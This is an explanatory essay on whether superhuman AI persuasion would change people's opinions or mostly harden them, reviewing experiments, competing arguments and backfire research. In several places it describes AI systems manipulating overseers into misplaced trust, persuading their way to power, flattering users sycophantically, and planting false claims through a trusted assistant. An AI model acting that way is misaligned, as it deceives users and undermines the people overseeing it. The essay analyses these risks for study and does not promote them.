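# Would superhuman AI persuasion change people's opinions or reinforce them?

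## What "toward" and "away from" an existing opinion mean, and how a shift is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to influence what people think, feel or do. The persuader is usually a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that learns to write by training on vast amounts of text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) says that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that political campaigns reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Some of the people who build these systems expect AI to become far more persuasive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in a 2023 post that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence (quoted in Tadepalli,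 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*).

It is less clear whether such a persuader would pull people away from the opinions they already hold or mostly harden them, and the dangers differ. An AI that can reverse opinions could swing an election, or talk the people who oversee it into trusting it when they should not. An AI that can only harden opinions would find both difficult, but it could make a society's existing mistakes permanent and turn lukewarm partisans into committed ones. The benefits differ too, since only an AI that can reverse opinions can talk someone out of a false one. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) fears both that AI could persuade its way to power and that it could entrench preferences people would not have formed with better reflection.

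### Persuasion, attitudes and beliefs

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This includes rational persuasion, which uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. It also includes manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents the facts, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception, the planting of false beliefs, is one kind of manipulation. The definition excludes coercion, which uses threats or other incentives that nobody could resist.

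Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as something else. The wider sense better suits a question about direction, because a flatterer can strengthen someone's opinion without giving any reasons.

El-Sayed and colleagues adopt a definition under which AI output is persuasive if it is likely to lead people to "shape, reinforce, or change" their behaviours, beliefs or preferences. A message that only strengthens someone's existing opinion therefore still counts as persuasion. Oxford University Press' *Persuasion and Social Influence*, a set of teaching materials, distinguishes the three verbs. Changing moves an existing attitude, reinforcing deepens commitment to one, and shaping happens when people meet something new and have to form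 a judgment. Shaping is neither toward nor away from an existing opinion, because someone who has never heard of a proposed tax, for example, doesn't yet have an opinion about it.

*Stories in Action*, a paper on storytelling as a means of persuasion, defines an attitude as a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, and a belief as an expectation about how likely some state of the world is. "The country should build more nuclear power stations" expresses an attitude, and "nuclear power causes fewer deaths than coal" expresses a belief. The two are often linked, but an argument can change one without changing the other. A person may accept the figures on deaths and still dislike nuclear power as much as before. The American Psychological Association's definition, quoted in *Mental health nurses' measured attitudes to people and practice*, a review of nursing research, also describes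 an attitude as "relatively enduring". A rating that someone gives a minute after a conversation is therefore only a first sign that their attitude has changed.

### What counts as superhuman

Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, sorts persuasive ability into crude tiers. The lowest is the median human, followed by the median professional at their own trade, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat negotiating. The peak human tier includes people like Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. A system is superhuman at persuasion if it is meaningfully better than such people on several important dimensions, even if it can't hypnotise anyone or make arguments that nobody can answer.

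AI does not yet meet that standard. Linch places the systems of mid-2026 somewhere between professional and peak human in laboratory settings, but only between the median human and the median professional in the world at large. In an earlier piece, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* (2026), Linch attributes the gap partly to the fact that persuasion includes building relationships, directing attention and founding ideologies, none of which a short chat about a policy tests.

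Other writers use "superhuman" more loosely. Tadepalli calls today's leading systems superhuman "on paper", citing studies like Hackenburg and colleagues', in which AI moved opinions further than champion debaters did in a single text conversation, but he argues that little of this power has shown up in ordinary life. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), a safety document for one of the company's earlier models, defined "clear superhuman performance" as beating the 95th percentile of human replies on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The models reached roughly the 80th to 90th percentile. But OpenAI had people grade how persuasive each reply seemed, from 1 to 5, and did not record whether anyone's opinion changed.

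These disagreements are hard to settle because persuasion covers many different tasks. The essay *Superhuman isn't well specified* describes a hypothetical system that is superhuman at getting people to donate $5 but subhuman at getting them to join a monastery. Another essay, *Levels of superpersuasion*, describes levels beyond the charismatic leader, rising to "hypnotic" influence and finally to complete control of a person's behaviour. Its author would be very surprised if that last level were possible. A system could fall well short of it and still meet Linch's definition.

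### The routes an opinion can take

An opinion moves away from where it began when a listener is persuaded by a counter-attitudinal message, which is one that argues against what they already think. For example, if a voter who opposes a new tax hears the case for it, they have moved away from their original opinion whether they now oppose the tax less or support it.

An opinion can harden in several ways. A counter-attitudinal message, which argues against the listener's view, can backfire and strengthen that view, although Ethan Porter of George Washington University said in Scientific American, commenting on recent persuasion experiments, that people do not reject facts merely because they clash with prior beliefs. A pro-attitudinal message, which argues for what the listener already thinks, can strengthen that view as intended. People can also seek out sources, including chatbots, that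 agree with them. An AI that has not been instructed to persuade anyone may still agree with its user or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

Of these, only backfire depends solely on how people respond to opposition. The rest depend on what people hear, and someone chooses that. A campaign decides whether to win over opponents or rouse supporters, a company decides how agreeable to make its product, or users pick the chatbot they like. The technology itself seems able to move opinions in either direction. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which they talked people into them.

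So to ask what superhuman AI would *mainly* do is to ask about human psychology and about how people would use the AI. A little arithmetic shows how much the use can matter. Let *q* be the share of conversations in which the AI argues against its listener's opinion. Let *a* be the average movement away from that opinion in those conversations, and *t* the average movement toward it in all the others. Then the net movement away is

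*qa* − (1 − *q*)*t*.

Suppose *a* is 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100 and *t* is 4. This AI moves people three times as far when it opposes their opinion as when it supports it. Yet if it opposes people in only one conversation in ten, the average shift is (0.1 × 12) − (0.9 × 4) = −2.4 points, so it reinforces opinions overall. It would have to oppose people in more than a quarter of its conversations for the overall shift to be away from their opinions.

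### How experiments measure a shift

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign participants to a message or conversation and question them afterwards. In the attitude experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each participant first answered three questions about a British policy proposal on scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the answers. The participant then had a text conversation, either with a persuader (AI or human) or with a chatbot that stuck to a neutral, non-political topic, and answered the same three questions again.

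The neutral chat is the control. In an invented example, the proposal is to build more nuclear power stations. Participants who talk to the persuader average 40 before the conversation and 53 after it, a rise of 13. Participants in the control group also start at 40 and finish at 41. Nobody argued with them about nuclear power, so their extra point must come from something else, perhaps from answering the same questions twice. Subtracting it leaves an effect of 12 percentage points (pp), where one percentage point is one unit on the 0 to 100 scale. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except the conversation. If participants chose their own group, those who picked the persuader might already have been wavering. Hackenburg and colleagues' statistical model refines this subtraction by comparing the later ratings across groups while adjusting for each person's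 earlier rating and for the issue.

Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, chatting with the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine.

Researchers who use other scales, say from 1 to 7, often report shifts in standard deviations (SD) instead, which measure how widely people's answers vary. If participants' ratings of nuclear power have a standard deviation of 24 pp, the 12-point effect is 0.5 SD. If their initial ratings had varied less, with a standard deviation of 12 pp, the same effect would be 1 SD. Using standard deviations makes different scales comparable, but it also makes a shift look bigger when opinions varied less to begin with.

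### Where averages mislead

On a scale from 0 to 100, a person who rates a proposal at 80 can move at most 20 points further toward their own view, but 80 points away from it. Suppose a persuader always moves people a quarter of the way to the end of the scale it argues for. It would move this person from 80 to 85 by arguing for the proposal, and from 80 to 60 by arguing against it. An experimenter who compared the raw shifts of 5 and 20 points might conclude that people are four times easier to move away from their view than toward it, even though the persuader covered the same fraction of the available distance in both cases.

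Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 percentage points among people whose initial agreement with the proposal was fairly low (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those whose agreement was fairly high (the 75th). The difference may partly reflect the limits of the scale, since, as they note, people who already agreed had less room to change. Dividing each shift by the room available helps a little, but it treats a step from 99 to 100 as total success. No rescaling can detect changes beyond the end of the scale. Someone already at 100 may leave a conversation more certain, readier to act and harder to argue with later, but their rating will still be 100, so reinforcement is easy to undercount.

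An average also doesn't show who moved. Suppose a hundred people all rate a proposal at 20, and a persuader raises the average by 8 points. Everyone may have moved to 28, leaving the proposal with no supporters, or ten people may have moved to 100 while the other ninety stayed at 20. So some researchers also count conversions. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of the participants who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to AI, against 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. AI's lead was 16.5 percentage points in conversions and between about 4 and 8 points on the scale in average ratings. Both measures are valid, but a conversion count includes someone who crosses the middle of the scale by moving from 48 to 52 and leaves out someone who moves from 5 to 45.

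Polarization is growth in the distance between two groups' opinions, and reinforcement doesn't always cause it. For example, an AI might move everyone 8 points in whichever direction it argues. If it argues in favor to equal numbers of supporters at 80 and opponents at 20, the supporters move to 88 and the opponents to 28. The supporters' opinions are reinforced, but the groups remain 60 points apart.

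| What the AI does | Supporters | Opponents | Gap | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| Argues for the proposal to everyone | 88 | 28 | 60 | 58 |
| Agrees with each person | 88 | 12 | 76 | 50 |
| Argues against each person | 72 | 28 | 44 | 50 |

When the AI argues for the proposal to everyone, both groups move toward it by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 60. Supporters, who are half the people, harden their opinion, and opponents soften theirs. When the AI instead agrees with each person, every opinion hardens and the gap widens to 76, but the overall average stays the same. Researchers therefore have to compare each person's opinion with that person's own starting point to see the direction of the shift.

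Hackenburg and colleagues fixed the stance in advance, so their persuaders argued for it both to people who opposed it and to people who already agreed. Their headline average therefore mixes movement away from existing opinions with movement further toward them. In Tomaino (2026), *From People to Prompts*, participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise, with a language model that always argued against their starting position. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and moved further, than those who thought they were talking to a person. Any persuasive effect in this design is movement away from the prior opinion, and the design doesn't measure how much the same model would have hardened those opinions by agreeing with them.

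## The arguments for large shifts and for small or reinforcing ones

In October 2023, Sam Altman made a prediction about superhuman persuasion, which he said "may lead to some very strange outcomes" (quoted in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). He described a more specific fear in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. He said that one kind of accident scared him more than criminals misusing AI or an AI system seizing power on purpose. In this accident, the whole world talks to a single model, which keeps learning from those conversations and "subtly convinces you of something" without anyone intending it. Such a model would harden the opinions of people who already agreed with it and change everyone else's. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he found people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman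 said he hoped Cowen was right.

Others have argued both positions at greater length, mostly from history, evolution and analogy. Writing out their premises makes the gaps in their arguments easier to find.

### The argument for large shifts

Five premises support the conclusion that a capable enough AI system could shift people's opinions a long way, including away from those they now hold.

1. *Some people have already changed other people's minds profoundly.*

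*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if humans such as Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon Bonaparte could win so much power over other humans, a superintelligent AI could too, perhaps by backing several ambitious people and concentrating on whoever made progress. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes treats what the most charismatic humans could achieve, given plenty of information about one person and plenty of time with them, as a lower bound on what is possible. She suggests that one way to estimate that bound is to look at how much people's spouses change their views.

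These cases prove that deep change can happen, but we hear about them because they succeeded. Suppose a cult recruiter approaches 1,000 strangers, and five of them join, hand over their savings and break with their families. We are likely to hear about those five but not about the 995 who didn't change. The recruiter may also be good at spotting people who are lonely or already searching for something, in which case much of the skill lies in finding receptive people rather than persuading them. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* itself concedes that adults are hard to convert, and that religions have grown mostly through births, conquest and adoption.

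The recruiter's 0.5% success rate could be enough for an AI whose only goal was to gain a following, since 0.5% of 100 million users is 500,000 people. But that rate doesn't show what happens to the opinions of the other 99.5%.

Critics also say that the dictators were lucky. Lenin failed for years until a war created an opportunity. The essay replies that an AI could also wait for an opportunity or help to create one. This is a fair reply about power but a weaker one about persuasion, because if a leader has to wait for a crisis to make the public receptive, much of the change in opinion is due to the crisis.

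2. *The best human persuaders are nowhere near the limit of what is possible.*

Scott Alexander, who worked on the AI 2027 forecast of very rapid AI progress, defends this premise in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) by comparing charisma to sprinting. If a law of nature stopped anyone from running faster than 15 miles per hour, many athletic people would reach that speed and nobody would stand out. In fact, Usain Bolt stands out at the far end of a bell curve. Alexander thinks charisma is similar, with Bill Clinton in Bolt's place.

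On a bell curve, about one person in a thousand is more than 3.1 standard deviations above the average, one in a million more than 4.75, and one in eight billion more than about 6.3. So the human record for persuasion depends on how many humans there are, and it would be a strange coincidence if the best of eight billion were exactly at the limit for any possible persuader. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander makes the same argument about intelligence in general, saying that progress will level off eventually but that nobody has a compelling reason to think it will do so just below the human level.

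This is a good argument against a ceiling at the level of the best humans, but it does not show how much room there is above them. Unlike running speed, charisma has no natural unit, so a bell curve of charisma scores may partly reflect how someone chose to do the scoring. More importantly, ability could keep rising while its effect on listeners levels off. For example, an average persuader might move people 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, a champion 8, and an AI as far above the champion as the champion is above average only 9. That AI would be better than every human who ever lived, but it would move listeners just one point further than the champion.

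3. *One system could combine the methods of many persuaders and fit them to each listener.*

People differ in who can persuade them. Alexander tells readers who would have resisted Steve Jobs to think of someone they would not have resisted, such as a favourite writer they like because she "thinks so clearly". A superintelligent AI could at least combine the skills of all these people.

How much a system would gain by combining many persuaders' approaches depends on whether those persuaders win over the same listeners. Suppose ten persuaders each succeed with one listener in ten. If their successes are independent, about 65% of listeners (1 − 0.9¹⁰) would yield to at least one of them. If the same tenth of listeners yields to all ten, combining the approaches still reaches only 10%. The system must also work out which approach suits which person. That may be hard, because in the largest experiment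 Simon describes, tailoring answers to people's attitudes and demographics did not add much.

An AI would have other ways to find out what persuades people. Many copies of an AI system could pool what they learn from millions of conversations, more than a human persuader could have in a lifetime. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for about 30 million ten-minute conversations with an AI. The participants could then report their opinions, and the developers could train the system on the results. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests building an accurate simulation of the listener, trying many arguments on it, and using whichever works best.

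Both methods depend on the quality of the feedback. As Barnes notes, what people say right after a conversation isn't always what they believe, and data on lasting changes take longer to collect. Follow-up surveys would help. A simulated listener has a similar weakness, because a search through thousands of arguments will find some that work on the simulation because of its errors but wouldn't persuade the real person.

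4. *Persuasion can work on emotions, identity and expectations as well as on reasons.*

Linch thinks AI persuasion is reasonably likely to go well beyond the best humans in the near future. Besides debating skill, Linch includes emotional pressure, true facts selected to mislead, appeals to a person's self-image, control over what they pay attention to, and changes in what they think *other people* believe. For example, a general might join a coup after becoming convinced that all the other generals support it. If the others become convinced of the same thing, the belief becomes true even though it was false at first.

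This gives a persuader many more tools. Someone whose opinion is part of who they are may not be moved by reasons alone, but might change their mind if a friend changes how they see themselves. But the general may still think the coup is a terrible idea and join because he doesn't want to be on the losing side. This kind of influence could be catastrophic without changing anyone's opinion, so it supports Linch's worry about AI takeover better than it supports a forecast that people's opinions will reverse.

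5. *People will give AI systems the time and trust that persuasion needs.*

Barnes thinks the shortage of personal attention is the main limit on persuasion today. Canvassers get a few minutes with each voter, whereas a partner gets years. An AI companion or assistant could spend something closer to a partner's hours with millions of people at once, so it could have a very large effect even if it were no more charismatic than a persuasive human. A single conversation would not have to convince people permanently, as long as the AI became the source they trusted most and they came back before the effect wore off.

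She describes three versions of this. In the most demanding, which she calls highly competent persuasion, people know that the AI may lie and show them fake evidence, but half of them still come to trust it more than their other sources for at least the next few days. In another, half of the people who get a personalised companion bond with it emotionally within months, and it affects their opinions as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. In the last, half of the people with a highly competent assistant start to rely on it for answers they can't check, because it has been right when they could check.

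In 2021 she estimated how likely each was to become technically possible, given about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning. She gave highly competent persuasion a 15% chance and each of the other two a 30% chance, and called these numbers "very made-up".

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) answers the objection that humans are stubborn by arguing that they have less reason to resist a trusted assistant than a salesman. In its example, a politician ignored an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill and later had to find $40 million for emergency repairs. When the same AI reports that a longtime adviser is disloyal, the politician has good reason to believe it and no reason to single out this claim for checking. Colleagues who refused to trust such a useful system would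 fall behind.

This is the most plausible route to large shifts because it doesn't require magic words, but it has limits. The essay predicts that the AI will persuade most people of slightly crazy things, but not of anything like 1 + 1 = 3, and that it will frame claims to fit what people already believe. The politician has gained a false belief about one adviser, but his politics haven't changed. The example doesn't show whether a long series of such steps could reverse his position on an issue he cares about.

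### The argument for small or reinforcing shifts

People on this side often combine two conclusions, that AI won't move opinions very far and that it will mostly move them further in the direction they already lean. These need different premises, because a weak persuader wouldn't strengthen anyone's opinion much either. The first three premises below concern the size of the shift, and the last two concern its direction.

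1. *Natural selection has already made people good at persuading and hard to manipulate.*

Barnes accepts the evolutionary argument for small shifts despite her worries. In ancestral groups, people who could manipulate others had an advantage, and so did people who could resist manipulation, so there shouldn't be many easy tricks left to discover. Another commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that evolution did much less to perfect human mathematics than human persuasion, and so expects AI to surpass humans at mathematics long before persuasion.

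The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives the fullest account of human resistance to persuasion in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that if most of what people heard were useless or harmful, they would have evolved to ignore it. Since they do listen, they must have ways to separate good information from bad, which he calls "open vigilance". People compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and judge whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. Mercier rejects the common view that liars and listeners are in an arms race, because it assumes that people started out gullible. The host of his 80,000 Hours interview summarises his view as being that we are much too hard to influence rather than too easy.

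These mechanisms are "open" in the sense that they let people change their minds when they get the right evidence, while still guarding against harmful beliefs, according to Mercier's own page about the book. His account therefore predicts that people will resist bad arguments from dubious strangers and be more receptive to good arguments from competent and well-meaning sources, rather than dig in whenever someone disagrees with them. An AI system that usually gives accurate advice would look competent and well-meaning. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that people are discriminating listeners, but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

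Some of the resistance that evolved against human persuaders should also work against a machine, because an implausible claim is implausible whoever makes it. But other checks rely on deception taking effort and carrying risks for a human. A stranger who writes 600 words in answer to someone's question has evidently gone to some trouble, while a chatbot can produce 600 words with almost no effort. A human liar has to keep the story straight and may lose friends if the lie is discovered. However, people might be more suspicious of a machine than of a person. Altman told Cowen that people trust other people much more than they trust AI, although he also said that users consistently named ChatGPT as their most trusted product from a big technology company.

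Listeners evolved alongside persuaders, so they could evolve resistance to persuasion. Running faced no such evolving resistance, so the fact that cars outrun every sprinter doesn't show that AI could overcome people's defenses against persuasion. The evolutionary argument is therefore a decent reason to expect few simple tricks that work on everybody, but a much weaker reason to expect people to resist a patient adviser who knows a lot and is usually right.

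2. *Mass persuasion usually fails, and the famous exceptions told people what they already wanted to hear.*

Mercier argues that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion by religious leaders, politicians and advertisers fail. His examples, in an abstract for a talk at the University of New England, range from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns. Barnes found a similar pattern. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. Effects were also small in the studies of propaganda and misinformation she looked at, such as one or two percentage points of the vote. MKUltra, the CIA's secret research programme on mind control, had little success either.

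Some sceptics go further and doubt that extraordinary persuasive talent exists. Famous politicians typically rose to power once or twice, in one country and one set of circumstances. A chess champion keeps beating new opponents, but no known leader has won over a series of very different societies. Successful salespeople owe much of their success to finding the right customers and trying many times, and hypnotists work best on people who want to be hypnotised. But a politician has only one career, and losing an election or a war tends to end it, so politicians have little chance to repeat their success elsewhere. Researchers can test an AI system thousands of times on different people and issues, so they can find out whether its skill is general even if the question is never settled for humans.

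The claim that great persuaders merely voiced what their audience already wanted is hard to check, because a crowd may cheer a demagogue whether he repeats its opinions or creates them. To tell the difference, we would need to know what his followers thought before they heard him, and for most of history nobody asked them. Even if the claim is true, a leader who changes no one's mind can still reinforce people's opinions by showing them how many others agree, making them more committed and organising them to act. The consequences of this may be enormous.

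The record of failed persuasion is also limited, because it mostly concerns brief messages that were the same for everyone. Barnes points out that the interventions in the studies she looked at were usually tiny, such as a few minutes of television a week. The failure of television adverts doesn't show that months of private conversation would fail.

3. *Extra skill at persuasion soon stops paying off, especially when people would have to act against their own interest.*

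Sceptics think persuasion has a low skill ceiling, closer to that of noughts and crosses than to the much higher ceiling of chess, because social life is full of chance, success is hard to measure, and listeners resist. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, so a superintelligence could do no better against a careful child than another careful child could.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that no intelligence could prevent because the outcome depends partly on chance, and that humans already perform close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think most experiments don't test this. Participants lose nothing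 by changing an answer on a questionnaire, and even giving a £20 bonus to charity is the sort of thing people do voluntarily.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that events are already falsifying the prediction. It cites an experiment in which an AI beat humans in most debates, but this has no bearing on self-interest. It also cites suicides linked to chatbots and a man's plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, which a chatbot may have encouraged. These cases do concern self-interest, but they come from an enormous number of users, and in some of them the chatbot may have reinforced an existing state of mind. Whether AI can persuade people to make real sacrifices is still an open question. In one experiment, AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did, but Linch notes that the sums were fractions of a pound.

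The reply is stronger on irreducible error. Human methods for predicting protein structure plateaued at about 40% accuracy, but DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%, so a plateau in human performance can reflect the limits of human methods rather than irreducible error. Persuasion may be different, though, because a protein has a structure to discover, while people can become wary when someone tries to persuade them.

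Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people are less protected from AI persuasion than their prediction might seem to imply. Most political opinions do almost no harm to the person who holds them. A voter who changes sides on nuclear power usually doesn't lose money or friends, and one vote hardly ever decides an election. A persuader can also present a request as being in the listener's interest, for example by telling a politician that it will help with re-election.

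4. *Rival persuaders will cancel each other out, or drive people to listen only to their own side.*

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) suggests that language models could have a negligible effect on what people believe. Advertisers, campaigners and governments have been refining persuasion for a long time, so AI may not improve on their best messages. The effects may also cancel out if both sides of an argument use AI.

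Whether the effects of opposing AI systems cancel out depends on who hears which system. Suppose two systems argue for opposite sides of an issue, and each can move a listener 10 points on a 100-point scale of support. A supporter at 70 and an opponent at 30 who both hear both systems will stay where they are. If each hears only the system on their own side, they will move to 80 and 20, even though the systems are no more persuasive than before.

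Barnes gives a reason to expect reinforcement. Once persuasion becomes powerful, people have more reason to fear it, so they will try to keep themselves and their children to material that fits their ideology. In the extreme, society could split into isolated groups that can no longer reason or cooperate with each other. On this account, superhuman persuasion would reinforce opinions because it works so well, and evidence that AI can talk people out of their views would make that outcome more likely.

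The argument depends on people being able to see the persuasion coming. They can't in Altman's accident, and neither can the politician with the trusted assistant. The argument also depends on rivals being evenly matched. If one company or government had a much better system than everyone else, its opponents could not cancel out its influence, though their followers could still refuse to listen to it.

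5. *Developers will train AI on what users like, and users like agreement.*

Barnes warned in 2021 that training AI on simple customer feedback would tend to produce sycophantic systems, which would confirm people's existing views and make their mistakes harder to correct. Even a system that wasn't very persuasive could do this, and a more persuasive one would presumably reinforce those views more. But the argument depends on commercial incentives, and developers can respond to them differently. The same training methods would produce a system that argues against its users if someone were willing to pay for it.

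### What evidence could settle

Both sides could be right about how well AI can persuade a listener who hears it out and still disagree about how it will affect a society. Evidence could help settle the following claims, which would greatly reduce the disagreement.

1. *Better persuaders keep producing larger shifts.* If the best humans and successive AI systems all bunch up around the same average shift, then listeners are setting a limit. If each new system pulls clearly ahead of the last, the limit is further off.

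2. *Different persuaders win over different people.* Researchers could expose the same people to several persuaders and count how often it is the same participants who yield.

3. *People who hear a strong case against their opinion move toward it.* The alternatives are that they stay put or dig in. Small movements would fit both arguments, but widespread backfire would be very bad news for the argument for large shifts.

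4. *Trust carries over from questions people can check to questions they can't.* An experiment could give participants an assistant that is reliably right for weeks, and then have it make a claim that is false but hard to verify.

5. *The shifts last, and people act on them.* Barnes distinguishes beliefs that guide what people do from beliefs they profess mainly to show which group they belong to. The second kind is probably easier to change and matters less, so a questionnaire alone can't settle this. Participants would have to give up something they value, months later.

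6. *Outside experiments, people often hear AI argue against what they think.* Here the evidence would have to come from records of ordinary use: which systems people choose, what they ask for, and whether they stay when the answer is unwelcome.

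## How existing opinions shape the response to human persuasion

By 1960, many social scientists thought that persuasion mostly reinforces what people already think. Experiments from 1979 onwards seemed to show that opposing evidence can even strengthen people's original opinions. Larger, better-designed experiments have found almost no sign of this, although most human persuasion changes opinions very little in any direction.

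### Where the idea of reinforcement came from

The idea comes mainly from a study of the 1940 US presidential election, which Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet published in 1944 as *The People's Choice*. They interviewed the same group of about 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, roughly once a month from May to November. About half stuck with the party they had favoured at the start, which the researchers called reinforcement. Fewer than one in ten switched candidates. The keenest partisans followed the campaign most closely, but mostly read and listened to their own side.

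Joseph Klapper reviewed this and later research in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) and concluded that mass media reinforce opinions far more often than they convert people. In his account, people choose messages they expect to agree with, interpret them to fit their existing views and remember the parts that suit them, while family and friends discourage them from changing their minds. He allowed that media could create opinions on new issues, where people had no existing opinion to defend, and could convert people whose friends were already pushing them toward the new opinion.

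The Erie County interviews can't show how much the campaign reinforced voters' opinions. A voter who backed Willkie in both May and November may have grown more committed because of the campaign, or may have ignored it, and would give the same answer in either case. The interviews also can't show how committed voters would have responded to the other side's arguments, since they heard relatively few of them. To find that out, researchers have to choose which arguments each voter hears.

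### Experiments in which people seemed to dig in

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) ran the most famous of these experiments at Stanford University. They surveyed 151 students in class and picked 48 with firm and consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. For each study, the student first saw only the result, then read about the methods, other researchers' criticisms and the replies. The students rated how well done and how convincing each study was, on scales from −8 to 8, and reported how their own opinions had changed.

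Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one that favoured deterrence and one that didn't. Supporters rated the first study 3.1 points higher for quality, while opponents rated the second 1.8 points higher. People judge evidence partly by whether they like its conclusion, which psychologists call biased assimilation. Reading the same mixed evidence apparently moved the two groups further apart. Supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it.

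*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that participants spent longer on arguments that clashed with their beliefs, worked harder to refute them and judged them weaker.

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) brought this work into political science. Motivated skepticism is the idea that people scrutinise unwelcome arguments harder because they want to keep their opinions. Students gave their views on gun control or affirmative action, then chose arguments to read from a board that showed only each argument's source, such as the National Rifle Association or Citizens Against Handguns. They mostly chose arguments from their own side, and their opinions were more extreme afterwards. In a separate task, students rated four arguments for a policy and four against it. They spent more time on the arguments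 they disagreed with and put more effort into criticising them.

In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2008; final version 2010) tested corrections of false beliefs. In their first experiment, 130 undergraduates read a mock news article quoting President George W. Bush in a way that could suggest Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. A randomly chosen group also read a clarification that no such weapons had been found. Conservatives who read the clarification were more convinced that the weapons existed than conservatives who didn't. The researchers called this a backfire effect and reported several instances of it across four experiments, which also covered tax cuts and stem cell research. Random assignment made this stronger evidence than the earlier studies. But the result for conservatives came from only a fraction of the 130 students, whom the researchers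 had also divided into groups to test whether thinking about their own death made them more defensive.

### Why the evidence for backfire collapsed

Taber and Lodge criticised the 1979 experiment for asking people to report how their own opinions had changed. A student might rate her support for the death penalty at 6 out of 7, read both studies, and still rate it at 6 if asked again. But if a researcher instead asks how her opinion has changed, she may say she is more in favour now, meaning only that her side seemed to have the better evidence.

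Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people, who read the same mixture of evidence. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favour and opponents 3.1 points against, an even bigger split than in 1979. But comparing people's ratings from before and after reading the evidence gave a different result. Other researchers had already repeated the experiment using that comparison, and none found that the two sides moved apart.

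The experiment also lacked a comparison group. Every student read both studies, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of either one on opinions, or show what would have happened if the students had simply thought about the death penalty for an hour. Some of the original figures weakly suggest the opposite conclusion. After seeing only the result that favoured deterrence, supporters reported moving 1.3 points toward the death penalty, and opponents also reported moving toward it, by 0.4 points. After seeing only the opposite result, supporters reported moving 0.7 points against it and opponents 0.9. The two groups' reports diverged only after they had read the methods and criticisms.

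People can also appear to polarize when they are making up their minds. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) distinguishes between people who move from a moderate position to an extreme one and people who move from a neutral position to a moderate one. It found that mixed evidence makes some moderates extreme, but not often.

Taber and Lodge's result has a different problem, because their students chose what to read. Suppose every argument moves every reader one point in the direction it argues. A supporter of gun control who reads six arguments for it and two against ends up four points more in favour, and an opponent who reads the reverse ends up four points more against. Their opinions have polarized even though neither resisted any argument. Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010) used a similar board but randomly varied how much unwelcome information it contained.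 Small amounts had no detectable effect, and larger amounts moved people in the direction of the information.

Other researchers rarely found the backfire effect that Nyhan and Reifler saw in their experiments. Guess and Coppock report that Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran 36 versions of the experiment on different issues and found backfire in only one. Porter and Wood then tested more than fifty factual corrections for their book *False Alarm* (2020) and found no backfire. Nyhan and Reifler later joined Wood and Porter in work that also counted against the effect.

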